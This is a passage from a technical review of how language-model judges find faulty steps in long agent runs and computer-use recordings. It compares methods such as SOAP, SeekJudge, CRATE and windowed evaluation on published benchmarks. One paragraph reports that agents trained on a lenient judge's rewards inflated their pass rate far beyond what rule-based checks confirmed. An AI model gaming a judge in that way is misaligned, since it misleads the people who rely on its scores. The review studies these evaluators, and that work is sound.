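| Step by step | GPT-5 | 24.3 | 18.4 |
| Binary search | GPT-4o | 22.2 | 4.6 |
| Binary search | GPT-5 | 41.8 | 21.8 |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-5 | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 |

A better judge nearly doubled the accuracy of binary search on the short logs, with no change in what the judge saw. On the Magentic-One logs, GPT-5 still did no better than chance when it read everything at once, but it reached 18% to 22% with the other two procedures. The logs and the judge were the same, so different odds of guessing correctly cannot explain this gap. The gap amounts to four or five of the 29 test logs. The procedures also use different questions and different numbers of calls, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of showing less of the log.

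The methods with the best scores in the table change more than the reading order. ErrorProbe divides the work among several calls. It first tags likely kinds of failure and maps which parts of the log depend on which. Three judges then plan the investigation, carry it out and decide.

SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, asks no question, so it is not a step judge. An open model reads the task and the log up to step i, and SOAP records the model's internal activations for that step. It compares them with activations from other failed runs, in which nobody has marked the error, and computes a score S(i) that tends to be higher for decisive steps. A second stage corrects the score:

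S′(i) = S(i) + γ·B(i)

B(i) is an average of the later steps' scores, weighted by the model's attention to step i when it reads them, and γ sets the strength of the correction. A step's score therefore rises if suspicious later steps depend on it. The correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short logs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the Magentic-One logs. SOAP still needs some labels, because the researchers chose its settings using a labelled fifth of the logs.

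Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, also score steps without a judge. They compare an action's probability under a model trained with RL to its probability under the reference model from which that training started. On Who&When, this is nearly as accurate as a method trained specifically to find the faulty step.

### Reading the log again

Reading more of the log does not always help a judge. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to open the log themselves and ran each session for four turns. In the Continual Search condition, they told the judge at each new turn to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet examined. In the control condition, they told it only to reconsider.

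On the short Who&When logs, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 after the first turn to 0.437 after four turns of Continual Search, a loss of about ten logs out of 126. Reconsidering alone lowered it to 0.492. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 0.373 to 0.349 in both conditions. The median log has only 2,400 tokens, so the judge had probably read nearly everything in the first turn. Raj and colleagues think the later prompts then pressured the judge to change its answer.

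The result was different on MegaRCA-Mix, the paper's own set of 50 failures with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, but only to 0.479 when it just reconsidered its answer. It had opened about 70% of the available kinds of evidence after the first turn and 98% after the fourth.

In one case, the judge had blamed the agent for giving up after three seconds. The judge did not open the configuration file and console log until the third turn. These showed that the agent had waited the full three minutes of simulated time and that the environment had failed to respond. For GPT-5.5, however, reconsidering worked as well as searching on this set (0.569 for both), so unread evidence cannot be the whole explanation.

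### Separating length from the number of choices

A simple way to correct for chance is to use the formula for Cohen's kappa, with accuracy in place of agreement. This gives the following values for the results without the correct answers.

| Method | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Binary search, GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.31 |

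The disadvantage of the longer logs disappears for step-by-step reading and shrinks for the other two methods. Length may not explain the remaining disadvantage, because the two sets of logs come from different agent systems, and Magentic-One's failures may be harder to diagnose.

MegaRCA-Mix also avoids the problem of chance, because the judge assigns each failure to a category from a fixed list, so a longer log does not add possible answers. When Raj and colleagues split the logs into thirds by size, Opus 4.8 still did worse on the larger logs, and Continual Search no longer had any advantage in the largest third. This is better evidence that length matters, but each third has only about 17 logs. The set also mixes tasks from 19 benchmarks, so the largest logs may come from the hardest tasks.

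A controlled test would vary only the amount of history and keep the rated step, the question, the judge and the number of possible answers fixed. For example, a judge could rate the same 200 steps, half of them faulty, with 5, 20 or 100 earlier steps in the prompt. Every version would have to include the evidence needed for each rating, and the added steps would have to be irrelevant to that rating. The test should measure missed errors and false alarms separately, since a judge that flags more steps as faulty when the history is longer would find more errors but also raise more false alarms. Experiments that pad computer-use recordings with extra screenshots come closer to this design than the Who&When studies do.

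### How much earlier history helps

Earlier history is most clearly useful when the question is whether a step added something new. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, built this into the ratings they used to train research agents, which search the web and write reports. The standard is a list of requirements for the report. For each requirement k, the method keeps a record of the supporting points that the agent found before step t. When the agent opens a web page, the judge receives the page's content and these records, and scores how much new support the page provides for each requirement, written gₜ,ₖ. The step's credit is the sum of these scores:

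cₜ = Σₖ gₜ,ₖ

Only after scoring does the judge add the new points to the records. Suppose two pages contain the same fact and nothing else of use. With the record, the first page might get a credit of 1 and the second a credit of 0. Without it, both get 1, and training rewards the agent for collecting the same fact repeatedly. (Searches are rated differently: part of their credit comes from the pages that the agent opened later, so it depends on what happened after the search.)

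An agent trained with these credits and a reward for the final report averaged 61.7 over four benchmarks, against 58.2 for one trained with the final-report reward alone. The second agent received no step credits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the record of earlier evidence. The scores also measure the quality of the agents' reports, not the accuracy of the ratings. Adding the same amount of raw history might help less, because the record lists exactly what the judge needs for its question.

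A limited stretch of raw history may be enough for some purposes. SOAP drops the oldest steps once the prompt exceeds 8,192 tokens, and an average Magentic-One log has about 17,000, so SOAP must have scored many late steps without the beginning of the run in the prompt. It still had the highest accuracy on those logs in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison. They used the same limit throughout, so it is unclear whether more history would have improved the result.

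No fixed window can suit every step, because the relevant evidence may be any number of steps back. In the date-parsing run, the judge needs the four preceding steps to recognise that the search at step 5 repeats the one at step 1. If the agent had repeated the search at step 40 instead, the judge would have needed the 39 preceding steps.

### Where the evidence stands

A judge with a recency effect would give too much weight to the steps just before the rated action and too little to a search result from forty steps earlier. There is little evidence for this in failure logs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of all-at-once reading to the difficulty of finding details in a long context, but they did not test this by moving the same detail to different positions.

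Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that SOAP's uncorrected score often peaked too late. In one short log, step 1 ran code that tried to loop over an empty search result, and step 2 contained the resulting error message. The uncorrected score was highest for step 2, and the correction moved the peak to step 1.

The content of the steps explains this better than a recency effect does. Replacing the correction with a simple penalty for late steps raised accuracy on the short logs from 39.2% to only 40.7%, while tracing which steps depend on which raised it to 47.6%. The score seems to respond to visible symptoms, which usually come after their cause.

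Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report another indirect result in *StepFinder*. They trained a small network to score the steps of a log, with a built-in preference for early steps. Without this preference, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 27.0% on the short logs and from 23.0% to 20.1% on the Magentic-One logs, a difference of about three logs and two logs respectively. The preference would help even if the network had no bias toward late steps, because decisive errors come early, on average about a third of the way through a log. This is partly because the labelling rule favours the earliest error.

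Neither SOAP nor StepFinder is a language model that answers a question, so their results don't show how a step judge would behave. Plotting step-by-step accuracy against the position of the decisive step would not isolate the effect of earlier history either, because the stopping rule alone makes late errors harder to find. The judge has to pass more steps before it reaches them.

A direct test could add ten irrelevant steps to the date-parsing run, either before step 1 or between steps 1 and 5. Both prompts would have the same length and contain the same evidence, differing only in the distance between the first search and its repetition. If the judge rated the repeated search higher in the second version, it would be giving too little weight to older evidence. The added steps must leave the files unchanged, because otherwise searching again might be sensible.

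## Computer-use recordings padded with extra screenshots

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Its trajectory consists mostly of screenshots, about one per step, and the evidence that decides whether the agent succeeded may appear in only one of them. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a phone task in which the agent chose a park and gave an answer that read well. Two of three judges passed the run, although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park.

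A judge shown only the last few screenshots would miss that map, while one shown every screenshot would get it along with many other images. *SeekJudge* tests how these other images affect the verdict in a controlled experiment. Unlike the failure-log studies, the experiment keeps the decisive evidence in the prompt as the history grows. It measured verdicts on whole runs, not ratings of single steps.

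### The padding experiment

The runs came from CUAStepBench, a benchmark that the SeekJudge team built from 278 runs in 177 phone, desktop and web applications. Human annotators labelled every run as a success or failure, and each of the 5,634 steps as correct or incorrect. For the padding experiment, the team used Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, to select the 123 runs whose outcome can be judged from a single screenshot.

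The judge was CUAJudge, which Xue, Liao and colleagues developed to supply training rewards (*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). It lists what the task requires, picks out key screenshots, compares the first and last states of the environment, and then decides. In this experiment it ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and read all the images from a run in one pass.

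Every prompt contained the decisive screenshot. The team then added either other screenshots from the same run, in order, or noise images with no readable content that took up the same number of tokens.

For any number of images, the two versions of the prompt therefore have the same length and the same decisive screenshot. If length alone made the judge worse, its accuracy would fall in both versions. Any gap between the two accuracy curves must come from what the added images show.

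As real screenshots accumulated, F1 for successful runs fell from 68 to 61. With noise images instead, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. The team tentatively attributed the rise to meaningless tokens letting the model do extra computation, but did not test this explanation.

Codex may have picked the wrong screenshot as decisive in some runs. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the drop, because the added screenshots could supply the missing evidence in those runs, which should make padding look helpful.

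### The judge accepts more failed runs

The judge's precision in identifying successful runs, rather than errors, fell from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly. This means it accepted more successful runs and more failed ones, and most of the additional runs it accepted were failures.

The following counts are invented but match the published percentages. They assume that 50 of the 123 runs succeeded.

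| | Fewest images | Most images |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs accepted, of 50 | 43 | 47 |
| Failed runs accepted, of 73 | 34 | 57 |
| Precision | 56% | 45% |
| Recall | 86% | 94% |
| F1 | 68 | 61 |

In this example, the judge catches 39 of the 73 failures at first and only 16 at the end. F1 falls by just seven points because it doesn't count correctly rejected runs. A judge that accepted all 123 runs would still have an F1 of 58. The exact counts depend on the assumed number of successes, but the published figures imply about 70% more false acceptances for any such number.

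One plausible reason is that most screenshots of a failed run show real progress. Suppose the task is to centre a title and make it bold, and the agent only makes it bold. The screenshot that reveals the failure shows the title in bold but still on the left. The others show the right file, the right slide and the right menu. A weak judge may count all of these in the agent's favour.

The experiment can't separate this from plain distraction, because all the added screenshots came from the run being judged. A third condition with screenshots from an unrelated run would help. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses a stricter version of this design for questions about pictures. It adds up to five irrelevant images to the one that contains the answer, and for some datasets it excludes any added image that could support an answer by itself.

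Leniency matters more when a judge's verdicts are used as rewards. In *SeekJudge*'s reinforcement learning runs, agents trained on CUAJudge's verdicts raised their pass rate by 30.1 points according to CUAJudge, but by only 5.1 points according to the test environment's rule-based checks. With SeekJudge's reward, the corresponding gains were 13.7 and 9.5 points. *SeekJudge* did not vary the number of screenshots in these runs, so the gap can't be attributed to padding in particular.

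### Length and competing content in text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran a similar comparison with text. The model had to return a code given in a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Liu surrounded that statement with either neutral filler or an equal length of statements in the same form. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model and prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy was at least 0.96 with neutral filler and between 0.11 and 0.21 with competing statements. Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same river.

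The way language models distribute attention offers an explanation. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the evidence's match to the query and sⱼ is the match of each other item. Suppose the evidence scores 5. A thousand neutral tokens that score −5 add only 6.7 to a denominator of 148, which leaves the evidence with 96% of the attention. Two near-copies that also score 5 reduce its share to a third. Liu found that the measured share predicted the errors much better than length did, but did not intervene on attention, so this does not establish the cause.

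Something similar may happen with screenshots. A run can contain several screenshots of the same form with different values, and the judge may confuse these with one another more easily than with unrelated images.

Length alone can still affect accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted 30,000 whitespace tokens between a maths problem's description and its question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.0 points, although Gemini's rose by 6.2. Liu also found that whitespace lowered a small model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. Reading a detail off one screenshot is closer to Liu's lookup task than to solving a problem. A step judge that has to trace an error through several steps may be more sensitive to length than CUAJudge was here.

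### Would other judges drift too?

The padding experiment tested only one judge, and its model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is unusually lenient. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models on 1,019 runs with human verdicts, showing each model the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 99.8% of the successful runs but rejected only 59.9% of the failed ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and rejected 88.9% of the failed ones.

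Sun and colleagues also varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen. Accuracy moved by two or three points, without a trend. This is compatible with the padding result, because an older screenshot can supply missing evidence as well as distract the judge, and the two effects may cancel. Their judges also relied mainly on the text. Removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas changing the screenshots changed 5% to 7%, no more than repeating the same prompt with some randomness. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that extra screenshots harm a strong judge much when it also has the full text log.

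A stronger model can reject more successful runs. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that reads up to 30 screenshots at once in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, the share of failed runs the judge accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

### Finding the screenshot before reading it

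SeekJudge, the system, splits judging into finding the right screenshot and reading it. It does this with four roles, which the paper calls agents:

1. The Condense agent looks at the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
2. The Ground agent looks at the screenshot before the action and works out what the agent clicked. A raw log entry gives only coordinates, such as "click 128, 453".
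3. The Seek agent reads the resulting written timeline. If the timeline does not settle the matter, it picks one screenshot and writes a specific question about it.
4. The Analyze agent sees only that question and that screenshot, and answers in text. The Seek agent adds the answer to its notes and can ask again, for up to eight rounds.

In the park example, the timeline might record that a map of nearby parks appeared. The Seek agent could then generate a question about which park on that map was closest. Each call contains at most two images, so the Analyze agent doesn't process the map together with all the other screenshots. But the Seek agent has to identify the map as relevant from the timeline.

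At the end, SeekJudge scores the run and puts every step into one of nine classes. Three count as errors: a wrong action that spoils the final result or whose result a later step uses, a pointless repeat, and a false claim of completion. Detours count as correct, so in the date-parsing run, opening the old copy at step 2 would pass. The repeated search at step 5 would probably be an error. SeekJudge rates steps from a condensed hindsight view, since the timeline covers the whole run and whether an action counts as wrong depends on what came later.

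### What the summaries and the search add

The team removed parts of SeekJudge and measured F1 on CUAStepBench again, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Seek role and Gemini 3.0 Flash in the Analyze role. ZJUSCL's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* defines an error as the positive class for steps, so a lenient step judge has low recall rather than low precision.

| Parts in use | Whole-run F1 | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|
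| Summaries, click descriptions and search loop | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| Summaries and click descriptions | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| Click descriptions only | 67.1 | 34.3 |
| Summaries only | 72.3 | 40.1 |

Adding the search loop raised F1 by 7.0 points for steps and 2.3 points for whole runs. Step ratings may gain more because they need evidence from many places in the run. Without the loop, removing the summaries lowered step F1 by 4.4 points. Removing the click descriptions instead of the summaries raised it by 1.4 points, but this may be noise, since a recall of 43% on about 500 error steps already has a sampling error of about two points.

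The 4.4-point difference does not show that summaries work better than raw screenshots. Without the loop, the judge works from the timeline alone, so removing the summaries leaves it with only a list of actions. The team did not test removing the summaries while keeping the loop, and the loop could have recovered some of the missing information.

The comparison between judges comes closer to testing the effect of reading screenshots separately. CUAJudge and OS-Themis, another judge for computer-use agents, do not label steps themselves, so the team gave them SeekJudge's step prompt.

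| Judge | Model | Precision | Recall | Step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4 | 20.4 | 27.3 |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 12.6 | 21.2 |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

SeekJudge-9B is a single small model that the team trained on the outputs of larger models to fill all four roles. The fairest comparison is between the three rows that use Qwen3-VL-8B, where SeekJudge leads CUAJudge by 6.1 points. About two thirds of the steps CUAJudge flags are errors, but it misses 87% of all errors. The systems also differ in ways other than the number of images per call, so the lead does not isolate the effect of padding on step ratings.

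All of these scores are low. Only about 9% of the steps are errors, so a judge that flagged every step would have an F1 of about 16, slightly above OS-Themis. Even the best system misses more than half of the errors, and about half of its flags are wrong. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is hard by design. The team kept runs on which an earlier version of SeekJudge with large models was unsure, and an independent expert who judged the runs blind reached an F1 of only 82.2 on whole runs. No comparable human score exists for individual steps.

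### Separate step scores in training

SeekJudge's default training reward uses the step classes only as an average. For run i with Nᵢ steps it is

Rᵢ = Sᵢ + (2/Nᵢ) Σₖ sᵢₖ

where Sᵢ is the score for the whole run and sᵢₖ is the score for step k, from −0.15 for a wrong action to +0.15 for completing a sub-goal. GRPO then gives every step in the run the same credit. The team also tried a variant in which each step keeps its own score:

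Rᵢₖ = Rᵢ + 2sᵢₖ

UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B were trained on tasks in Chrome, tasks in the slide editor Impress, and operating-system tasks. The table shows the change in test success, in percentage points, when the variant reward replaced the default.

| Model | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

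The average change is −1.6 points. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, which gives this average a standard error of about 1.2. The results are therefore compatible with no effect or a small loss. The two largest changes have opposite signs and come from the domain with only 12 test tasks.

Errors in the step ratings are one likely reason for the lack of a gain. At its benchmark accuracy, SeekJudge-9B catches 33 of every 100 real agent errors and wrongly flags 41 sound steps. If it mistakes a neutral step for a wrong action in a 15-step run, the default reward for the run falls by 2 × 0.15/15 = 0.02. In the variant, that step loses another 0.30. Random mistakes partly cancel when ratings are averaged, but the variant's extra penalty means each mistake directly discourages a particular action.

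The scoring scheme may also give too little credit to preparation. Selecting a title and opening the format menu count as neutral steps, while the click that applies the format completes a sub-goal and scores 0.30 more, although all three actions are necessary. SeekJudge's variant compares every step in a group with one common average, whereas Fan and colleagues, in their work on WebShop, compared each step with the average for that kind of action.

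The variant also had less room to improve results than the step ratings in the ALFWorld experiments. Those experiments compared step ratings with an outcome reward alone, while SeekJudge's default reward already includes the average step score. Adding that score raised test success from 33.6% to 38.8% for UI-TARS on Impress, the only setting where the team tested the addition.

Training the variant on human step labels would help separate these explanations. If the variant then beat the default reward with the same labels, the judge's errors would be the main problem. If it still brought no gain, the problem would more likely be how the reward turns step classes into credit.

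## Long runs cut into windows, summarised or searched

SeekJudge condenses a run into a timeline and lets the judge look up single screenshots. Other designs send the whole run in one request, cut it to a fixed length, feed it to the judge in windows, or use summaries or search alone. Each design risks hiding different evidence from the judge. Most of the experiments measured verdicts on whole runs, so a design that did well in them may not give good ratings of single steps.

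### Everything in one request

Sending the judge the whole run avoids losing evidence beforehand. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 305 computer-use tasks. Each task has an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order. For every step, the judge identifies the subgoal the agent was working on. It then assesses whether that subgoal was feasible in the environment, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. An average run has 55 steps, each with a screenshot, and is about 145,000 tokens long.

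The team tried two other designs first. The first asked a separate question for every pair of step and subgoal, which took about 500 calls for an average run just to establish what each step targets. These calls can run in parallel, but each pair is judged separately from the rest of the run, so the answers can jump between subgoals in an order the task does not allow. The second made one call per step and listed the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. This cut the number of calls to 55, but they had to run one after another. The judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier calls, so the team combined all the steps into one request.

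They give no accuracy figures for the designs they rejected, so it is unknown whether the single request rates steps better or is only cheaper and faster. The version with one call per step had a clear risk because its prompt forbade going back to an earlier subgoal. If the judge wrongly decided at step 12 that the agent had moved on to subgoal 4, it could not label the next steps as work on subgoal 3. The final prompt keeps this rule, but the judge can now read the later steps before it labels step 12.

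The table compares the labels with those of human annotators. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Sol is the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models tested, and Luna is the least expensive. Both were run at their highest reasoning setting.

| Label for the step | Independent human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
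| Subgoal feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Progress made | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Subgoal completed | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The progress label is closest to an ordinary step rating, and the judges did much worse on it than the reviewer. Luna's 52.8 is barely above the 50 or so that coin flips would get. The progress score also leaves out steps where the judge got feasibility wrong.

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than the other labels. That can explain only a small part of the gap, since the human reviewer still scored above 90 on both. With more reasoning, Sol's score rose from 69.5 to 74.7 on progress but fell from 67.5 to 61.9 on feasibility. It labelled fewer subgoals infeasible (5.1% of cases instead of 9.7%), while the annotators labelled 15.3% infeasible.

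In three repeated runs, the average score varied by no more than 0.6%. The team does not report how many individual labels changed. A request can contain hundreds of screenshots and 500 megabytes of data, and Claude, Gemini and the open models returned errors when the team tried to send such requests.

The prompt in *DENSE* (2026) also has the judge score every action in one pass over the complete run. It adds an instruction to keep the labels consistent with one another and to consider whether later events undid an action or made it redundant.

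### Cutting the history to a budget

If the run does not fit in the judge's context, the simplest solution is to drop the oldest steps, as Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues do in SOAP. They always keep the task description and the step being scored, so the judge sees any constraint in the task description but may miss one that came up during the run. Suppose that at step 6 a coding agent opens a file whose first line is a warning that a script generates the file and will overwrite manual changes. If the agent edits that file by hand at step 90 and step 6 has been dropped, the edit will look sound to the judge.

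*StopLoss* (2026) cuts much more. It trains a small model to predict whether a run will fail, using at most the last three steps. It limits each action to 700 characters and each result to 900. If the text is still longer than 1,600 tokens, the program removes part of the middle and marks the gap. Unlike many comparisons of judges, the paper's comparison gives the larger judges the same shortened text as the small model, so the cuts cannot explain any difference between their predictions.

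A program can also choose what to cut based on its content. The method in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) first removes material that repeats an earlier output. It then shortens the lowest-priority outputs, starting with the longest, until the run fits a fixed character limit.

Removing repeats probably does little harm to a verdict on the whole run. But when the judge rates a single step, the repetition may be the fault it should find, as with the second search in the date-parsing run. A note reading "same output as step 1" would make the waste easier to spot, while deleting the output without a note would hide it.

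### Windows with carried state

A judge can also read the whole run in pieces, carrying information forward from each piece to the next. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meituan's LongCat team, tests agents that order food, book restaurants and buy train tickets for a simulated user. The conversations take roughly 50 to 100 turns. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads them in ten-turn windows that overlap by two turns.

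This judge checks a list of criteria for the task, such as "restaurant within 500m", rather than rating actions. All criteria start as false. At each call, the judge receives one window and the current status of every criterion, then updates the statuses. The agent succeeds only if all criteria are true at the end.

In the following invented example, the user needs a restaurant with step-free access.

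| Window | Turns | What happens | Correct status | Status if marks are permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | A search lists Harbour House (ramp) and Pier Grill (stairs only). The agent books Harbour House. | true | true |
| 2 | 9–18 | The agent orders a delivery. | true | true |
| 3 | 17–26 | The agent cancels the table and books Pier Grill. | false | true |

With permanent marks, the run passes even though the user ends up with the wrong restaurant. *VitaBench* is inconsistent about whether marks are permanent. In its description of the method, a criterion satisfied in any window stays satisfied. But the published prompt allows the judge to change true back to false if the assistant overturned an earlier correct conclusion in the current window, as happens here. The evaluation does not report how often the judge catches such a reversal.

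Even a judge that can remove marks might not remove this one. The fact that Pier Grill has only stairs appears in window 1, and the prompt carries forward each criterion's status but not the search results behind it, so in window 3 the judge sees only that the agent replaced one restaurant with another.

Permanent marks would do more damage in training. The LongCat team suggests using the criteria as a detailed training signal, though it does not test this. A natural credit for window w is the change in the number of satisfied criteria:

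c_w = Σⱼ (sⱼ,after − sⱼ,before)

where sⱼ is 1 if criterion j is true and 0 otherwise. With permanent marks this sum can never be negative, so cancelling a good booking costs the agent nothing. With removable marks, window 1 earns +1 and window 3 earns −1.

The team compared the windows with a single call on the whole conversation, using human verdicts on runs by the model GLM-4.5.

| Judge's set-up | Run verdicts correct | Criterion verdicts correct | κ for run verdicts |
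|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and windows | 95.0% | 88.5% | 0.828 |
| Criteria, whole conversation | 90.0% | 87.6% | 0.604 |
| Windows, no criteria | 22.0% | – | 0.018 |

The windows improved verdicts on whole runs by five points, but verdicts on single criteria by only 0.9. Kappa makes the improvement look larger because few runs succeeded, so a handful of errors changes it a lot. The kappa of 0.604 seems too low, since the study's other figures imply about 0.65. The list of criteria mattered far more than the windows, since the judge passed 91% of the runs without it.

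The judge can also carry forward a written summary instead of a list of marks. The CodeArts Model Team does this in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) to select training data for coding agents. Its method, STITCH, cuts a run only where no action is waiting for its result, unless a piece reaches the maximum length first. The judge reads each piece with a summary of what came before, divides the piece into sub-tasks and scores each sub-task from 1 to 10. When it scores later pieces, the judge cannot see any earlier details that the summary left out.

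Training on data selected in this way raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 26.6% to 43.4%. Training on runs selected by standard filtering raised it to 34.4%. However, STITCH also filters whole runs with a statistical model before the judge reads them, so the gain is weak evidence that the carried summary helps.

### A summary of every step

*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) condenses phone runs one step at a time. Its system, CRATE, shows a model the task, the screen before an action, and the action. The model writes a note on everything on the screen that bears on the task and on the effect of the action. In a final call, a model reads all the notes and the last screenshot, lists the conditions in the task and checks each one. If any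 condition is unclear, the run counts as a failure.

The model predicts the effect it writes in each note, because it does not see the screen that follows the action. If the agent taps "Save" and an error message appears briefly, the model may still write that the tap saves the file. The next note describes the next screen, but the message may be gone by then.

The team compared CRATE with two reduced versions on 62 runs from a real phone, 24 of which succeeded. Each verdict covers a whole run. The counts below are inferred from the published rates.

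| Judge | Input to the final call | Successful runs accepted, of 24 | Failed runs accepted, of 38 | Correct verdicts, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Notes and last screenshot | 22 | 8 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All screenshots and actions | 24 | 26 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Last screenshot only | 15 | 2 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | Notes and last screenshot | 19 | 7 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | All screenshots and actions | 19 | 8 | 49 |
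| GPT-4o | Last screenshot only | 11 | 1 | 48 |

With the raw screenshots, Qwen accepted most of the failed runs, much like the lenient judge in SeekJudge's padding experiment. The notes largely fixed this. For GPT-4o, the results with notes and with raw screenshots differ by a single run. The notes evidently helped a model that handles many images poorly, but there is little sign of a benefit for one that handles them well.

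Judges given only the last screenshot reached almost as many correct verdicts as judges given the notes, but they made different errors. Those with only the screenshot rejected many successful runs, presumably because the evidence was no longer on the screen. The notes keep some of that evidence. In one run, the task was to open two articles, and CRATE detected from the notes that the agent had opened only one.

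A summary can still omit an important detail, because the model writes it before it is clear which details will matter. CRATE cannot then recover the detail from an earlier screenshot, as SeekJudge can.

CRATE's only scores for single steps come from a safety variant, CRATE-S. It labels each action as risky or not from the action and the screen before it, without the task or any earlier step. Yang and colleagues tested it on MobileRisk, a set of 204 phone runs, half of them unsafe, with human labels for the first unsafe step. If t* is that step and t̂ is the first step flagged, the score is

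z = max(0, 1 − |t̂ − t*| / 5)

A judge that is two steps off scores 0.6, and one that is five or more steps off scores 0. On a scale of 0 to 100, CRATE-S averaged 28.8 with Qwen and 27.1 with GPT-4o. When prompted directly with the actions and screenshots, Qwen scored 17.6 and GPT-4o scored 20.6.

CRATE-S is better than direct prompting at finding the right step but still poor, perhaps partly because it doesn't see the user's task. Deleting a photo looks destructive on its own, but not if the user asked for it. CRATE-S shows a similar weakness when it judges whole runs, also without the task. With GPT-4o, it flagged 68 of the 102 safe runs.

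*PRInTS* (2025) compares a summary with raw history more directly. A model scores each step of an information-seeking agent after reading either a summary of the history, the last one, two or four steps, or the full history. The agent's average accuracy on two sets of questions was 7.7 points higher with the summary than with the full history. Adding more raw steps did not help. These results measure the agent's final answers, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the step scores.

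### Letting the judge search

With search, the full record stays on disk and the judge chooses which parts to open, so nobody has to select them in advance. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a fixed input on the same runs. The measure was again the verdict on the whole run.

Their runs are recordings of people working on desktop computers, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded one session for each. To create a failure, the team paired a recording with the other instruction in its pair, so the failed runs look like competent, finished work. In one, the instruction calls for a logo with a triangle but the recording shows a pentagon, and the recolouring and export that follow are exactly as requested.

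Judges with a fixed input received every screenshot and action in one request. To fit them in, the team shrank the screenshots to 512 × 332 pixels and, for some models, merged four of them into one image. Judges with search started from a text log of the actions and could open any screenshot. The table gives results for five of the models on the 528 hardest items, except in the last column, which is an average over all 1,373 items. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%.

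| Model | Balanced accuracy, fixed → search | Successes accepted, fixed → search | Failures rejected, fixed → search | Screenshots opened in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 → 80.9 | 56.4 → 71.8 | 80.7 → 90.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 → 77.7 | 70.0 → 65.6 | 84.7 → 89.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 → 69.2 | 85.9 → 67.4 | 47.2 → 71.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 → 70.4 | 93.8 → 75.3 | 61.5 → 65.4 | 6.0 |
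| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 → 46.8 | 63.0 → 61.7 | 57.1 → 31.9 | 1.0 |

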